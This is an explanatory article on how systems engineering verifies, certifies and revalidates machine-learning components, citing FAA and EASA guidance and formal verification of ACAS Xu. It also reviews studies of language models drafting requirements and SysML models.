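# Artificial intelligence in systems engineering: explainability, predictability and the revalidation of learning systems

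## What systems engineering requires and what a learned component changes

Systems engineering is the discipline of building large technical systems, such as aircraft, hospital equipment or weapons, from parts that many different people design, so that the whole does what its users need. Systems engineers write down what the system must do, check the finished system against those requirements, and control every later change. A learned component is a part whose behaviour developers obtained by fitting it to data rather than by writing rules. These methods are hard to apply to a learned component because nobody wrote its behaviour down, and because that behaviour may change after an authority has approved the system. Engineers, regulators and researchers disagree about what to do.

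### The life cycle

Systems engineering starts from stakeholder needs, which are what the people who will buy, operate, maintain or live near the system want from it, in their own words. Engineers turn these needs into requirements precise enough that someone can later check whether the system meets them. For example, the need "The crew should know when they are too low" might become the requirement "The system shall sound an alert within one second when height above ground falls below 500 feet with the landing gear up." In design, engineers divide the system into parts and assign each requirement to one or more of them. They then build or buy the parts and join them, a step called integration. *System Verification*, an entry in SEBoK, the field's shared reference work, calls for engineers to check every interface and interaction between the parts at this stage. NASA's systems engineering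 handbook advises finding as many errors as possible early and at the lowest level of integration, when a repair affects little else in the system.

Verification and validation are different checks, though people often run them together as "V&V". Verification is checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation is checking that the system, and the requirements themselves, serve the intended use. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats the questions that the software engineer Barry Boehm used to distinguish them in 1984: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation. An altitude alert can pass every test of its requirement and still fail validation because the requirement is wrong, for instance if the alert goes off on every normal approach to a hilltop airfield and pilots learn to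 ignore it.

In certification, an authority formally accepts that a system meets the rules for its use. This acceptance covers one configuration, which is a specific set of hardware running a specific version of the software. Engineers use configuration control to keep the system consistent with what was accepted. Before anyone alters a part, they record the proposed change, identify the requirements and tests it affects, and get approval from a named person or board. The plan for verification and validation is controlled too, and NASA has its writers specify who may approve changes to it. Once the system is in service, operators report faults, the manufacturer looks for patterns, and some of their findings lead to further changes.

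All of this assumes that the system does not learn, even though the people around it do, and that it will produce the same outputs from the same inputs in twenty years as it does today.

### One alert, built twice

For the altitude requirement, the designers assign the measurement of height to a radio altimeter, which times a radio echo from the ground, and the comparison to a small program in the alerting computer. Apart from housekeeping code, the program is one line: if height is below 500 feet and the gear is up, sound the alert. A tester enters heights of 501, 500 and 499 feet with the gear up and with it down, adds a test for a failed altimeter, and times the response. A dozen tests can check much of what the program does, because the result of the comparison changes only at the threshold. If the program works at 499 feet, it will also work at 300, and anyone can see why by reading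 the line.

Engineers call the resulting chain traceability. A reviewer can trace any line of code back to the requirement and the need that justify it, and forward to the tests that exercise it. If the authority later asks for 600 feet, engineers can use the chain to find which line to edit and which tests to repeat.

Now suppose the manufacturer of a light aircraft wants the same alert without the cost of a radio altimeter, and uses a camera pointed at the ground instead. The developers collect 200,000 pictures from flights on which they measured the true height, and label each one "low" or "not low". Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning. *Artificial Intelligence*, by Brown, McDermott and colleagues in the same reference work, also describes unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm groups data without labels, and reinforcement learning, in which a program tries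 actions and a reward function scores them.

The detector is a neural network, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Write f(x; θ) for its output on picture x with parameters θ, and y for the correct label. Training is a search for values of θ that make the average penalty over the n training pictures small:

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here L is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label. The computer works out in which direction to nudge each parameter to bring the penalty down, nudges them all slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times, until the error on a separate batch of pictures stops improving. The developers then freeze the parameters and measure the error on a test set, pictures that played no part in the fitting. (Machine-learning practitioners call the batch that decides when to stop a "validation set". It has nothing to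 do with validation in the engineers' sense.)

With this detector in place, the top link of the chain still holds, because crews still need the warning. The requirement holds only in part. "Below 500 feet" still has a meaning, but the detector receives pixels, not a height, and no document describes what stubble, wet sand or a snowfield at dusk looks like from 500 feet. That part of the requirement is specified only by the pictures the developers collected. If they collected few of snowfields, they have in effect specified very little about snow, whatever the wording of the written requirement.

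The requirement cannot be traced to any specific part of the code. The program that runs the network is short and easy to check, but its multiplications and additions could equally be used for another task, such as recognising cats. Only the table of parameters makes it an altitude alert, and no entry in that table corresponds to 500 feet. If the authority changes the threshold to 600 feet, the developers must relabel their pictures and retrain the network, which may change every parameter.

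A learned component is also harder to test. A black-and-white picture of a million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take 256^1,000,000 forms, a number with about 2.4 million digits, so any test set is a tiny sample. A right answer on one picture also doesn't guarantee a right answer on a similar one, whereas a right answer at 499 feet did guarantee one at 300. A tester can instead make a statistical claim. Suppose 3,000 pictures, drawn at random from the conditions of use, produce no miss. A detector that missed one picture in 1,000 would pass such a test only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05), so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below one in 1,000. To claim a rate below one in a million, the tester would need about three million pictures, and successive frames from one flight hardly count as separate draws.

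Test cases are difficult to draw at random from the conditions of use, which is why the operational design domain matters so much for learned components. The term, familiar from automated driving, means the stated conditions for which developers design a system and an authority approves it. For the detector, these might be daylight use over land without snow cover, between 200 and 2,000 feet, with one model of camera. Testers sample from that domain and operators stay inside it. This only partly solves the problem, because people describe a domain by the conditions they notice, and a network's output may depend on something nobody thought to list, such as the grain of one camera's sensor.

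Brown and colleagues name non-determinism among the reasons why such components are hard to validate. The word is somewhat misleading for a detector with frozen parameters, which, rounding aside, gives the same answer whenever it is shown the same picture. The difficulty is that nobody can work out its answer to a new picture without running it. Brown and colleagues are more convincing when they break validation into steps: obtain a result, compare it with the expected one, judge the degree of compliance, and decide whether that degree is acceptable. The decision takes expert judgement, and an expert who cannot tell why the detector missed eight pictures has little basis for deciding whether those misses matter.

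### Four kinds of change

So far the detector has been a fixed model, a learned component whose parameters do not change while it is in service. If its parameters can change, or if it stays in service long enough, someone will have to revalidate it. Revalidation means establishing again, after a change in the system or its surroundings, that the detector is fit for its use. Four kinds of change can make this necessary. They differ in who makes the change and in whether anyone can test before it takes effect.

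Learning in operation means that the system's parameters change during service in response to what it encounters. The detector might compare its output with a satellite-navigation height after each flight and adjust itself. Within a week, every aircraft in the fleet would carry a different detector, and none would carry the one that the authority approved. In the approaches that Brown and colleagues describe as current, a person checks what the system has learned and consciously decides to deploy it. Learning in operation can remove that check and decision. *T&E as a Continuum* (2023) describes American defence testing as a practice of separate, costly test events that does not explicitly account for systems that continue to learn in service.

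An update is a new version that developers train offline and then release. For example, they add last winter's snow pictures, retrain the detector, test it and send it to the fleet. They have time to test, and configuration control works as usual, with version 2 replacing version 1. But engineers lose the means to limit the retesting. After an edit to the one-line program, they need to rerun only a handful of tests, whereas a retrained detector may miss wheat fields that the previous version detected, even though nobody intended to change how it handles wheat.

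Brown and colleagues observe that many companies buy or license ready-made models and do no training of their own. The aircraft manufacturer might take a general vision model from a supplier and fit only its last stage to aerial pictures. When the supplier replaces the general model, every product built on it changes too, possibly without notice. NASA's verification rule still applies to such parts, since it covers a product "whether built, coded, bought, or reused". The rule is hard to follow for a buyer who has neither the training data nor control over release dates, and harder still if the model runs on the supplier's servers.

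Even if a model is fixed, its test results can stop describing its use because the world around it changes. For example, farmers may cover their fields with solar panels, or the operator may open a route across salt flats. Every parameter is the same as on the day of approval and the configuration record is in order, but the model now receives different data in service from the data on which developers trained and tested it. This is called distribution shift. Freezing the parameters rules out learning in operation but does not prevent this shift. Conventional alerts have a similar problem, since a radio echo can pass through dry snow and give too great a height, but in that case engineers know the physics and can predict where the reading will be wrong.

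### How the two fields met

Systems engineers began to treat these problems as a distinct research subject around 2019. Early that year, participants at a workshop hosted by the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) introduced the labels AI4SE and SE4AI, which are still used. Szajnfarber (2025), in *SERC Perspective*, defines AI4SE (AI for systems engineering) as the use of AI to support systems engineering practice. SE4AI (systems engineering for AI) is the use of systems engineering principles, adapted where necessary for AI, to build AI-enabled systems that are safe, robust and efficient.

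In the same year the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university-affiliated centre sponsored by the US Defense Department, developed a research roadmap under both labels. *AI4SE and SE4AI* (McDermott, DeLaurentis and colleagues, 2020) presented the roadmap in a special issue of INCOSE's magazine *INSIGHT*. The abstract of *The Updated SERC AI and Autonomy Roadmap 2023* (2023) dates both the work and its publication a year later, but the magazine's own record gives April 2020 as the publication date. According to *AI4SE and SE4AI Exploration* (Bank, Herber and Bradley, 2026), the special issue became the most downloaded in the magazine's history.

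AI researchers, for their part, approached systems engineering. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) planned a symposium called *AI Welcomes Systems Engineering* at Stanford for March 2020. The organisers moved it online because of the pandemic and held it again that autumn, with slightly more than 100 participants each time. *Systems Engineering and Artificial Intelligence* (Lawless, Mittu and colleagues, 2021) collects 25 chapters that came from the talks and later additions.

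The volume's central idea is interdependence. Engineers already know that some systems cannot be understood one part at a time. On the International Space Station, for example, upgrades to one module affected others. In a team, interdependence means that each member's actions and knowledge change the situation for the rest, so that together they build a shared context, or a common understanding of the situation. The editors hold that interdependent people outperform the same people working separately, and they want machines designed as members of such teams. Their evidence for this is limited. They cite a study of about 500 teams of scientists in which the best teams were the most interdependent, and they only propose that the finding extends to a person working with a machine.

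Lawless and colleagues use the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 as their main example. Its software detected her about six seconds before impact and selected the brakes 1.2 seconds before, but a one-second interlock against sudden manoeuvres delayed them. The human operator saw her one second before impact, about five seconds after the software detected her, and braked one second after impact. Lawless and colleagues conclude that the car was faster than the operator and responded as its makers had designed it to, but was "a poor team player" because it did not share what it had detected with the operator. The same facts could also mean simply that somebody left out a requirement for a warning. On either reading, the car was not fit for use even though it conformed to its design, and testing the software alone could not have shown whether the car and operator would cope together.

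The volume also includes a revised roadmap by McDermott, Blackburn and Beling, which divides research into three "waves". The first aims to make the decisions of AI systems transparent to developers and users, the second to make learning systems robust and predictable, and the third to build systems that adapt to their surroundings while in use. The expected outcome is "human-machine co-learning", in which people and machines change their behaviour by learning from or alongside each other. According to the roadmap, systems engineers have no methods for revalidating a system extremely fast, or "on the fly", and will have to develop them for the third wave.

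SERC has since revised the roadmap, but the gap remains. In *The Updated SERC AI and Autonomy Roadmap*, McDermott (2024) objects that machine-learning development is usually depicted as if the model were the whole system, and he wants testing to continue until the system retires. The report of a September 2025 workshop (SERC, 2026) also describes testing as continuous across the life cycle, in a list of key points partly generated by Google's Gemini. Both publications describe what engineers ought to do. Looking back over the decade in June 2026, Bank and colleagues still count five critical research gaps.

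Manufacturers and authorities take four positions on how to accept products with learned components, and some combine them. The first is to fix the model, which means certifying a component whose parameters stay frozen in service, as under aviation's rules, and treating any later version as a design change. The second is to approve changes in advance. The manufacturer sets out which updates it expects to make and how it will test them, so that the authority can accept the plan together with the product. The third is to bound the learner by adding a simpler component that engineers can verify by older methods and that can overrule the learned one. The fourth is to keep the argument current. Here the argument is the safety case, which uses evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and engineers must keep checking and revising it against data from service for as long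 as the system runs.

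## Using AI to do systems engineering work

Engineers also use AI as a tool for the engineering work itself. The tool is usually a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which can draft documents such as requirements. The tool is not part of the aircraft, but a mistake in a document it drafted can end up in the aircraft. Someone therefore has to decide whether an authority should approve the tool or whether it is enough for engineers to check its output.

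### Which tasks AI takes on

*Advancing systems engineering with artificial intelligence* (Poulsen, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) sorts 33 papers by the life-cycle stage they address. Requirements appear in 22 of them, architecture in 17, the detailed design of parts in 11, integration and verification in 8, and validation in 7. Researchers have mostly worked on producing documents, and much less on the later stages, where engineers find errors in those documents.

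A language model can draft requirements from interview notes or a usage scenario. It can also check existing requirements against INCOSE's published quality criteria, for instance that a requirement has only one possible reading.

Many teams now keep a design in a system model instead of separate documents. The model is a single connected record of parts, interfaces, behaviour and requirements. Each diagram is a view of that record, so an edit in one view appears in the others. SysML is a common language for such models. SysML v2 has a text form as well as diagrams, which suits language models because they produce text.

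A computer can score each attempt in a search through design options. Einsia's benchmark Frontier-Eng has 47 tasks in which a language model edits the code that defines a design, receives a score from a fixed checking program, and tries again until its budget runs out. Among eight models from around the start of 2026, GPT-5.4 had the best average rank (3.54), just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (3.63). These ranks only compare the models with each other and don't show whether any of the designs is good enough to build. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, describe a related use, surrogate models, which are fast learned approximations of slow simulations.

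AI can also set up the simulations. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report on their own company's system, which prepares airflow calculations for aircraft shapes that are new to it. The share of calculations that converged rose from under 1% to 74% over 100 single attempts. A calculation converges when it settles on a stable numerical answer, which can happen even if it was set up for the wrong problem.

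Some AI tools are designed for safety and certification work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a tool that drafts entries for a hazard analysis, and the links between them, for an engineer to accept or reject. AVweb reported in September 2026 that Xcert AI, an assistant for engineers working through certification requirements, was one of ten finalists out of 50 entries in a competition run by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). *LLMs as Judges* (2025) is about using language models to review assurance cases, which include safety cases.

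### From a need to a test

An engineer working on the earlier example, the simple altitude alert with a radio altimeter, might give a language model the need, "The crew should know when they are too low", with two pages about the aircraft, and ask for a requirement. The model might answer, "The system shall sound an alert within 1.5 seconds when height above ground falls below 400 feet with the landing gear up." This requirement has the right form, and a tester can measure everything in it, but the figures 400 and 1.5 were in neither the need nor the two pages.

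A reviewer has to do some engineering to check those figures. At a descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute, the aircraft loses 25 feet a second, so an alert at 400 feet leaves 16 seconds, or 14.5 after the permitted delay. Whether that is enough depends on how fast the crew reacts and how quickly this aircraft can stop descending. A flight-test engineer could catch the error, but a reviewer who reads only for wording would miss it.

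Next, the tool records a trace link from the requirement to the need. Suppose it picks the wrong need, a similar one about terrain warnings in cruise. The modelling software confirms that both ends of the link exist, but it cannot detect that the link is wrong. Months later, pilots revise the need for low-height alerts. Engineers follow the links to see what the revision affects, and they miss this requirement because it is linked to the wrong need.

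Then the tool writes tests at 401, 400 and 399 feet, with the gear up and with it down. It may leave out the case of a failed altimeter, but an experienced test engineer would probably notice that. The wrong threshold is harder to notice because the tests are based on the requirement that contains it. The alert sounds at 399 feet, every test passes, and verification is complete. Nobody compares the alert with the need again until validation, when pilots fly it in a simulator and find that 400 feet is too late. By then the 400-foot threshold is in the program, the tests and the certification documents.

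A human author can make the same mistakes, but an engineer using a language model can produce several hundred requirements, links and tests in an afternoon, and reviewers can't check them any faster than before.

### How good the drafts are

In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) compared AI-generated documents with an expert original. The US Defense Acquisition University had written the original documents to teach with the example of the Bulldog, an imaginary unmanned ground vehicle that detects and neutralises threats such as landmines. Topcu and colleagues divided these documents into about 52 passages and asked three models to write each one from a general description of the vehicle. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both from 2023, and Anthropic's Claude of the same period.

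The MAUVE algorithm scored from 0 to 1 how closely the generated text resembled the experts' text. All three models scored almost 0 with the first two sets of prompts. When the researchers limited each answer to four sentences, the scores rose to between 0.91 and 0.99. A length limit does not improve the engineering, so the jump is a good reason to distrust similarity scores as a measure of quality.

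Two people then coded the best-scoring set, Claude's, against the original without seeing each other's work, and a third combined their findings. They found three recurring faults:

- **Premature requirements.** For the vehicle's environmental attributes, the experts had asked only for compliance with environmental law and treaties. Claude specified operation from −20 to +60 °C, in sandstorms and in "adverse weather", which it did not define. Over half of the answers to 35 similar questions contained unsupported requirements of this kind.
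- **Unsubstantiated estimates.** Claude put the cost of one vehicle at $383 million, where the experts had written $0.6 million. It put the cost of owning the whole fleet at $25 million, against the experts' $3.5 billion, so its fleet cost less than one of its vehicles.
- **Overspecification.** The experts wanted the vehicle to detect more than 95% of mines. Claude wanted it to protect soldiers, civilians and infrastructure from threats that included natural disasters and disease, which no test could verify.

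Some answers were acceptable, notably a summary of the vehicle's military role. The evidence comes from one case, and Topcu and colleagues stress that more capable models had replaced these three before publication.

Examination results are more favourable. Bell and Longshore (2024), in *Introducing SysEngBench*, tested three small open models from 2023 on 116 multiple-choice questions from an introductory systems engineering course. Mistral answered 89% correctly, Orca 2 79% and Llama 2 78%. Wach, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Expertise*, enlarged the set to 1,144 questions, and GPT-4o, a May 2024 model, answered about 96% correctly. Two versions they had specialised on SysML v2 scored slightly lower. With scores this high, the test can hardly separate newer models from one another. It also measures recall of textbook knowledge, and a model that can define unit cost could still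 invent a figure for one.

Several teams have tested AI-generated system models, which can be partly checked automatically. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) reviews this work and cites TTool-AI, a tool whose diagrams were comparable to or better than those of master's students. In *A System Model Generation Benchmark from Natural Language Requirements* (2025), DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) had the highest word-for-word overlap with a reference SysML model, but scored only 0.04 out of 1. This score looks worse than it is because two correct models can name the same part differently. The benchmark's own measure is more informative and showed that GPT-4, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B tended to leave elements out, while the other language models tended to add elements that did not belong.

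*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large test. Four language models from the winter of 2025–26 (GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.2 and Mistral Large 2512) each translated 151 system descriptions into SysML v2. An industrial checking program then examined the 604 results for faults such as references to parts that do not exist. It accepted 51% at the first attempt (83% for Claude, about 40% for each of the others). LaVoie and colleagues sent each rejected draft back to the language model with the original description and the list of errors, and repeated this until no errors remained. Acceptance rose to 84% after one repair, 94% after two and 100% after at most seven.

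LaVoie and colleagues state that they did not test whether the models describe the intended systems. The checker would accept an alert at either 400 or 500 feet, regardless of which was intended. It could also accept a model from which the language model had deleted the troublesome part. According to *A Validated Dataset and Benchmark for Coherent Multi-Diagram SysML Models* (2026), earlier datasets also did not test whether several SysML views of one system agree.

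Language models are also unreliable as checkers. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested off-the-shelf models as judges of requirement quality and found that they missed real faults much more often than they raised false alarms, and that their results varied from run to run. In *MARQ* (2026), adding explicit systems engineering rules to such a checker helped on some criteria but traded one type of error for another on others. Models that judge whether code meets its requirements often reject correct code, as *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports for five models, and they also accept faulty code. Asking for more detailed judgements could make the false rejections worse.

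The clearest improvement from the 2023 models to those of early 2026 is in the form of the output, and much of it comes from putting an ordinary checking program in the loop. None of the newer evaluations repeats the close reading by Topcu and colleagues, so they don't show how often a current model invents a cost or a temperature limit.

### Whether the tool needs approval

Tool qualification means showing that a tool is dependable enough for engineers to rely on its output in certified work. Aviation had a rule for this long before language models. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that, under the software guidance DO-178C, an organisation that relies on a tool's output without fully verifying it manually must qualify the tool according to a companion document, DO-330.

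EASA (2026) applied the same principle to AI in a discussion paper for the Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Tools whose outputs somebody has "fully and independently verified" may not require qualification. An organisation that relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper is not binding and does not define "fully" or "independently". *The Competence Shadow* (2026) cites a draft ISO/IEC standard with an annex on AI-based software tools.

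Manufacturers have good reason to prefer the exemption. *ESBMC* (2026), a paper on a software verification tool, lists DO-330's requirements: a specification of the tool's intended behaviour and limits, a plan for verifying it, a process for handling anomalies, and control over which version developers use. Every release that changes the tool's capabilities may require qualification again. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), developers can reuse a tool without requalifying it only if the version and operating environment stay identical. A language model that runs on its supplier's servers meets these conditions poorly, because nobody can fully specify its behaviour and the supplier may replace it at short notice.

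There is also a principled case for the exemption. Authorities do not require tool qualification for engineers who write first drafts by hand. They rely on the later review, and a sound review should work whoever or whatever wrote the draft. This argument is strongest where a separate program can do the checking. In the system that Grosvenor and colleagues built, learned models only generate proposals, and fixed rules and validated physics calculations determine which are accepted. The engineers rely on the checking program, so that program should be qualified rather than the learned models.

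AI's usefulness is more doubtful where only a person can check its output. A reviewer would easily see that $383 million is an absurd price for a ground vehicle, but a temperature range of −20 to +60 °C looks like an expert's work, and verifying it requires the analysis that the draft was supposed to save. Topcu and colleagues warn that the faults they found are written in expert-looking prose and could be difficult to detect. They also say that practitioners tend to accept such output without verifying it, though their experiment did not measure this.

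Direct evidence on reviewers is scarce. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) notes that earlier research mostly evaluated the output of language models and involved people only to rate it. The paper also reports that language models have a negative effect on requirements inspection, in which people read requirements closely to find faults. This finding concerns people who inspect with a model's help, so it applies most directly to teams that use AI for the review itself, and only indirectly to how well an unaided reviewer catches errors in a generated draft.

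Screening requirements with a language model can let more faults through than having people read them all. Suppose, for illustration, that a language model drafts 1,000 requirements, 50 of them faulty. Reviewers who read them all and catch 90% of the faults miss five. Now suppose that, to save time, the reviewers read only the requirements flagged by a second language model, which flags 30 of the 50 faulty ones. The reviewers never see the other 20 and miss three of the 30, so 23 get through. *Two Truths and A Lie?* gives some reason for concern, since misses were the models' main error.

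The second model may not be independent either. Grosvenor and colleagues point out that it often shares the first model's training lineage and blind spots. EASA itself writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", yet for most documents the exemption depends on a human reader.

The exemption is sound in principle, but a manufacturer should have to show that it checks the outputs fully. It could plant known faults in generated drafts and count how many its reviewers find. If they found only 45 out of 50, the manufacturer could hardly call the outputs fully verified, and under EASA's rule the tool would probably need to be qualified.

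## Certify a model that does not change in service

Aviation authorities are the main supporters of the first position, which is to keep the model unchanged in service. They have to approve a specific component, and they cannot do that if it adjusts itself after every landing.

### Why authorities want the parameters frozen

The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first published in July 2024 by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, distinguishes "learned AI" (fixed models) from "learning AI" (models that learn in operation). For safety, the FAA is concerned with whether the algorithm remains under the designer's direct control. Developers can put a learned model through its whole assurance process before it is used in flight. With learning AI, "it is not possible to qualify each version", so they would have to show that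 the learning itself is safe.

Nobody could qualify each version. If 200 aircraft each fly four times a day and adjust their detectors after every flight, they produce 800 new versions a day. To repeat even the modest test of 3,000 pictures on each, the manufacturer would need 2.4 million freshly labelled pictures daily, and most of the results would be out of date by evening because the detectors would have changed again. Some adjustments would also make the detector worse. If the satellite-navigation height is wrong on one flight, the adjustment moves the parameters towards the wrong answer. The FAA expects that new safeguards, and perhaps new regulations, will be needed to deal with lessons like this that are inaccurate or do not generalise.

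The FAA is concerned with responsibility as well as testing, because aviation regulation relies on a designer who answers for the design. As automation takes over tasks from pilots, responsibility moves from the operator to the designer, and none of it can rest with the software. The agency therefore avoids describing these systems in human terms. It accepts that software can perform autopilot functions, but says that "AI cannot be a copilot". If one airline's routes change the model's parameters after delivery, the designer must answer for a component it has never seen, and could reasonably blame the airline. The agency does not state this consequence, but it is a strong argument for freezing the model.

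Freezing a model's parameters makes assurance possible, but it remains difficult. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for fixed models because they require only that any system perform its intended function and that its designer reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level. The guidance on how to demonstrate this is inadequate. It assumes that engineers can trace a design to its requirements and list the ways a part may fail, but listing them may be impossible for a neural network. The agency suggests extensive stress tests of the component, then of the system and the aircraft. By contrast, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* describes two paragraphs of the specifications for small aeroplanes as inadequate for such systems.

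The FAA is also exploring, with NASA, an approach that does not depend on traceability. The developer argues that the system has three "overarching properties", which are intent, correctness and innocuity. For the altitude detector, intent would mean that the stated behaviour is the one crews need. Correctness would mean that the detector behaves that way in foreseeable conditions, and innocuity would mean that anything else in the design has no unacceptable effect. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. A reviewer can see that the one-line program does nothing else, but a network with millions of parameters might also respond to the shadow of a wing.

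### Learning assurance step by step

EASA set out its method, called learning assurance, in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Developers take planned, systematic steps to show that they have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. They must also show that the resulting component meets its requirements and handles new data.

Engineers often draw development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to parts, then up the right side through tests of the parts, the system and the aircraft. For the learned component, EASA uses a W instead. The first half of the W covers data and training, and ends when developers verify the trained model on their own computers. The second half covers the version that will run on the aircraft.

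Developers begin by defining the requirements and the operational domain. EASA separates the conditions in which the whole system operates from the operational design domain of the learned component, which can also include parameters such as camera contrast or blur from vibration. The component's domain is usually the same as the system's or narrower. For example, an aircraft might fly at any hour of daylight while its detector's domain excludes times when the sun is close to the horizon. Developers may occasionally make a range wider, for instance by training on pictures from up to 2,500 feet so that the detector works well at its 2,000-foot limit. This step produces a list of parameters and ranges, requirements for performance and security, and a requirement to detect data from outside the domain.

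The next step is data management. EASA wants developers to record where each picture came from, who labelled it and how accurately, and to show that nothing corrupted it in storage. They must also show that the pictures represent the domain, and a count for each combination of conditions is far better evidence of this than the total. Suppose the developers divide the domain into five kinds of terrain, four kinds of light and six bands of height. The 200,000 pictures then fall into 120 groups, with an average of nearly 1,700 in each, but the group for wet sand at dusk from 500 feet may be empty.

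EASA also expects the training, tuning and final test pictures to be strictly independent at higher levels of risk, though it may tolerate some overlap at lower levels. If neighbouring frames from one flight end up in both the training and test sets, the detector is partly tested on pictures nearly identical to those it was trained on, and its score will be too high.

For training, developers choose and record the network's structure, the penalty and the stopping rule. The main product is the table of parameters. Another engineer can use the records to repeat the training and check whether the result is similar, which is useful when a good score might be partly due to a lucky starting point.

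They then verify the trained model on the test set, checking the average error, the error in each part of the domain, and whether small disturbances such as slight blur change the answers. EASA also has an objective on generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model may do on new data from the same domain. These bounds are often too loose to be useful for large networks, so most of the evidence for the detector would come from the test pictures.

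In the second half of the W, engineers turn the trained model into software or a chip for the aircraft. The FAA regards a trained model as "just a mathematical function" and its implementation as "entirely traditional", so conventional methods mostly apply. The implementation may still change the function slightly. To fit the detector into a small processor, engineers might round each parameter from 32 bits to 8, which leaves 256 possible values. A picture that barely counted as "low" may then count as "not low". Engineers therefore document every such conversion and its effect on the results.

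Finally, they test the implemented model on the target hardware, including its speed and memory use, and integrate it with the rest of the alerting system. They check the whole component against the requirements from the first step, and an independent reviewer checks the data and the training. These tests and reviews provide evidence about the version that will fly. A good score on the developers' own computers would not show that the alert sounds within one second, for example.

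The FAA requires assurance for each new version, and how much work the developers must repeat after retraining a model depends on what changed. If they add pictures of snow to a detector approved only for land without snow, they have changed its domain and must start again from the requirements. If they add more pictures of wheat, they can keep the requirements and the records for the old pictures, but must show again that the enlarged set represents the domain. In both cases the parameters are new, so the developers must repeat the verification of the trained model, the conversion and the tests on the aircraft's hardware, with test pictures that they have not used to choose between versions.

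### What a proof can add

A test set samples the domain. Formal verification uses mathematics to check every input in a chosen region, and it works on a fixed network because all the numbers in the calculation are known. The property usually has this form, where R is the region of inputs and B the set of unacceptable outputs:

there is no x in R for which f(x; θ) lies in B

The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had computed a table of advice for possible encounters. The table took up about two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate it in about three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either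 side. The system selects the advice with the lowest score.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Each network contains 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once we know which units are passing their number on, the whole network is a set of linear equations that a computer can solve quickly. But there are up to 2^300 such patterns, or about 10^90, too many for any computer to try. Katz and colleagues' program first solves the equations while ignoring the rule for the units, then repairs the units that break the rule. It splits the problem into two cases only where the repairs keep failing. The program either finds an input that violates the property or proves that none exists.

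The program proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, closing fast, and between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. Testing could not prove this, however many tests the networks passed. The program also found an input that violated another property, which concerned encounters with a large vertical separation. Several checks timed out, including those of four networks for one property, and some successful checks took more than a day.

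Each proof holds for only one set of parameters, so engineers have to run the checks again after retraining, which gives manufacturers another reason to keep the model fixed. With ACAS Xu, engineers can define "straight ahead and closing fast" as a range of angles and speeds, and the original lookup table supplies a reference answer. The FAA lists this use, in which a network stands in for equations that are too slow to solve in flight, separately from monitoring and image perception. Proofs are much less useful for a camera, because nobody can specify the set of all pictures of a snowfield from 499 feet. Engineers can usually prove only that small changes to the pixels of one particular picture don't change an image network's answer, and that proof doesn't cover the next picture the camera takes.

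Network size is less of an obstacle to verification than it was. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, while the 2022 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification programs, included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million. But these figures are not a fair measure of progress, because proving that a tiny disturbance to an input is harmless can be much easier than proving a rule over a wide region of inputs. Engineers must also check that the proof accounts for rounding on the aircraft's processor, since a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold there.

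### What authorities will accept so far

Authorities limit where even a fixed model may be used. Aviation grades parts by the harm their failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). In Issue 02, EASA excludes levels A and B at first for models trained on labelled examples, and accepts only level D for unsupervised learning. It also does not let engineers assign a model a lower level because other parts guard against its failure, as they sometimes can in conventional designs. The FAA also wants experience with minor functions first. In 2024 it thought common international methods for highly critical fixed models might be possible in three to five years. It gave a lower priority to assurance for AI that keeps learning in service, and expected that work to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years.

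Issue 02 is guidance, though EASA can refer to it in the formal requirements for a particular project. Its method suits models that developers finish training before release, and it recommends strict version control so that only tested and approved models go into production. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the agency moved towards binding rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025 for a three-month consultation. The proposal also responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to connect the new specifications to existing aviation rules.

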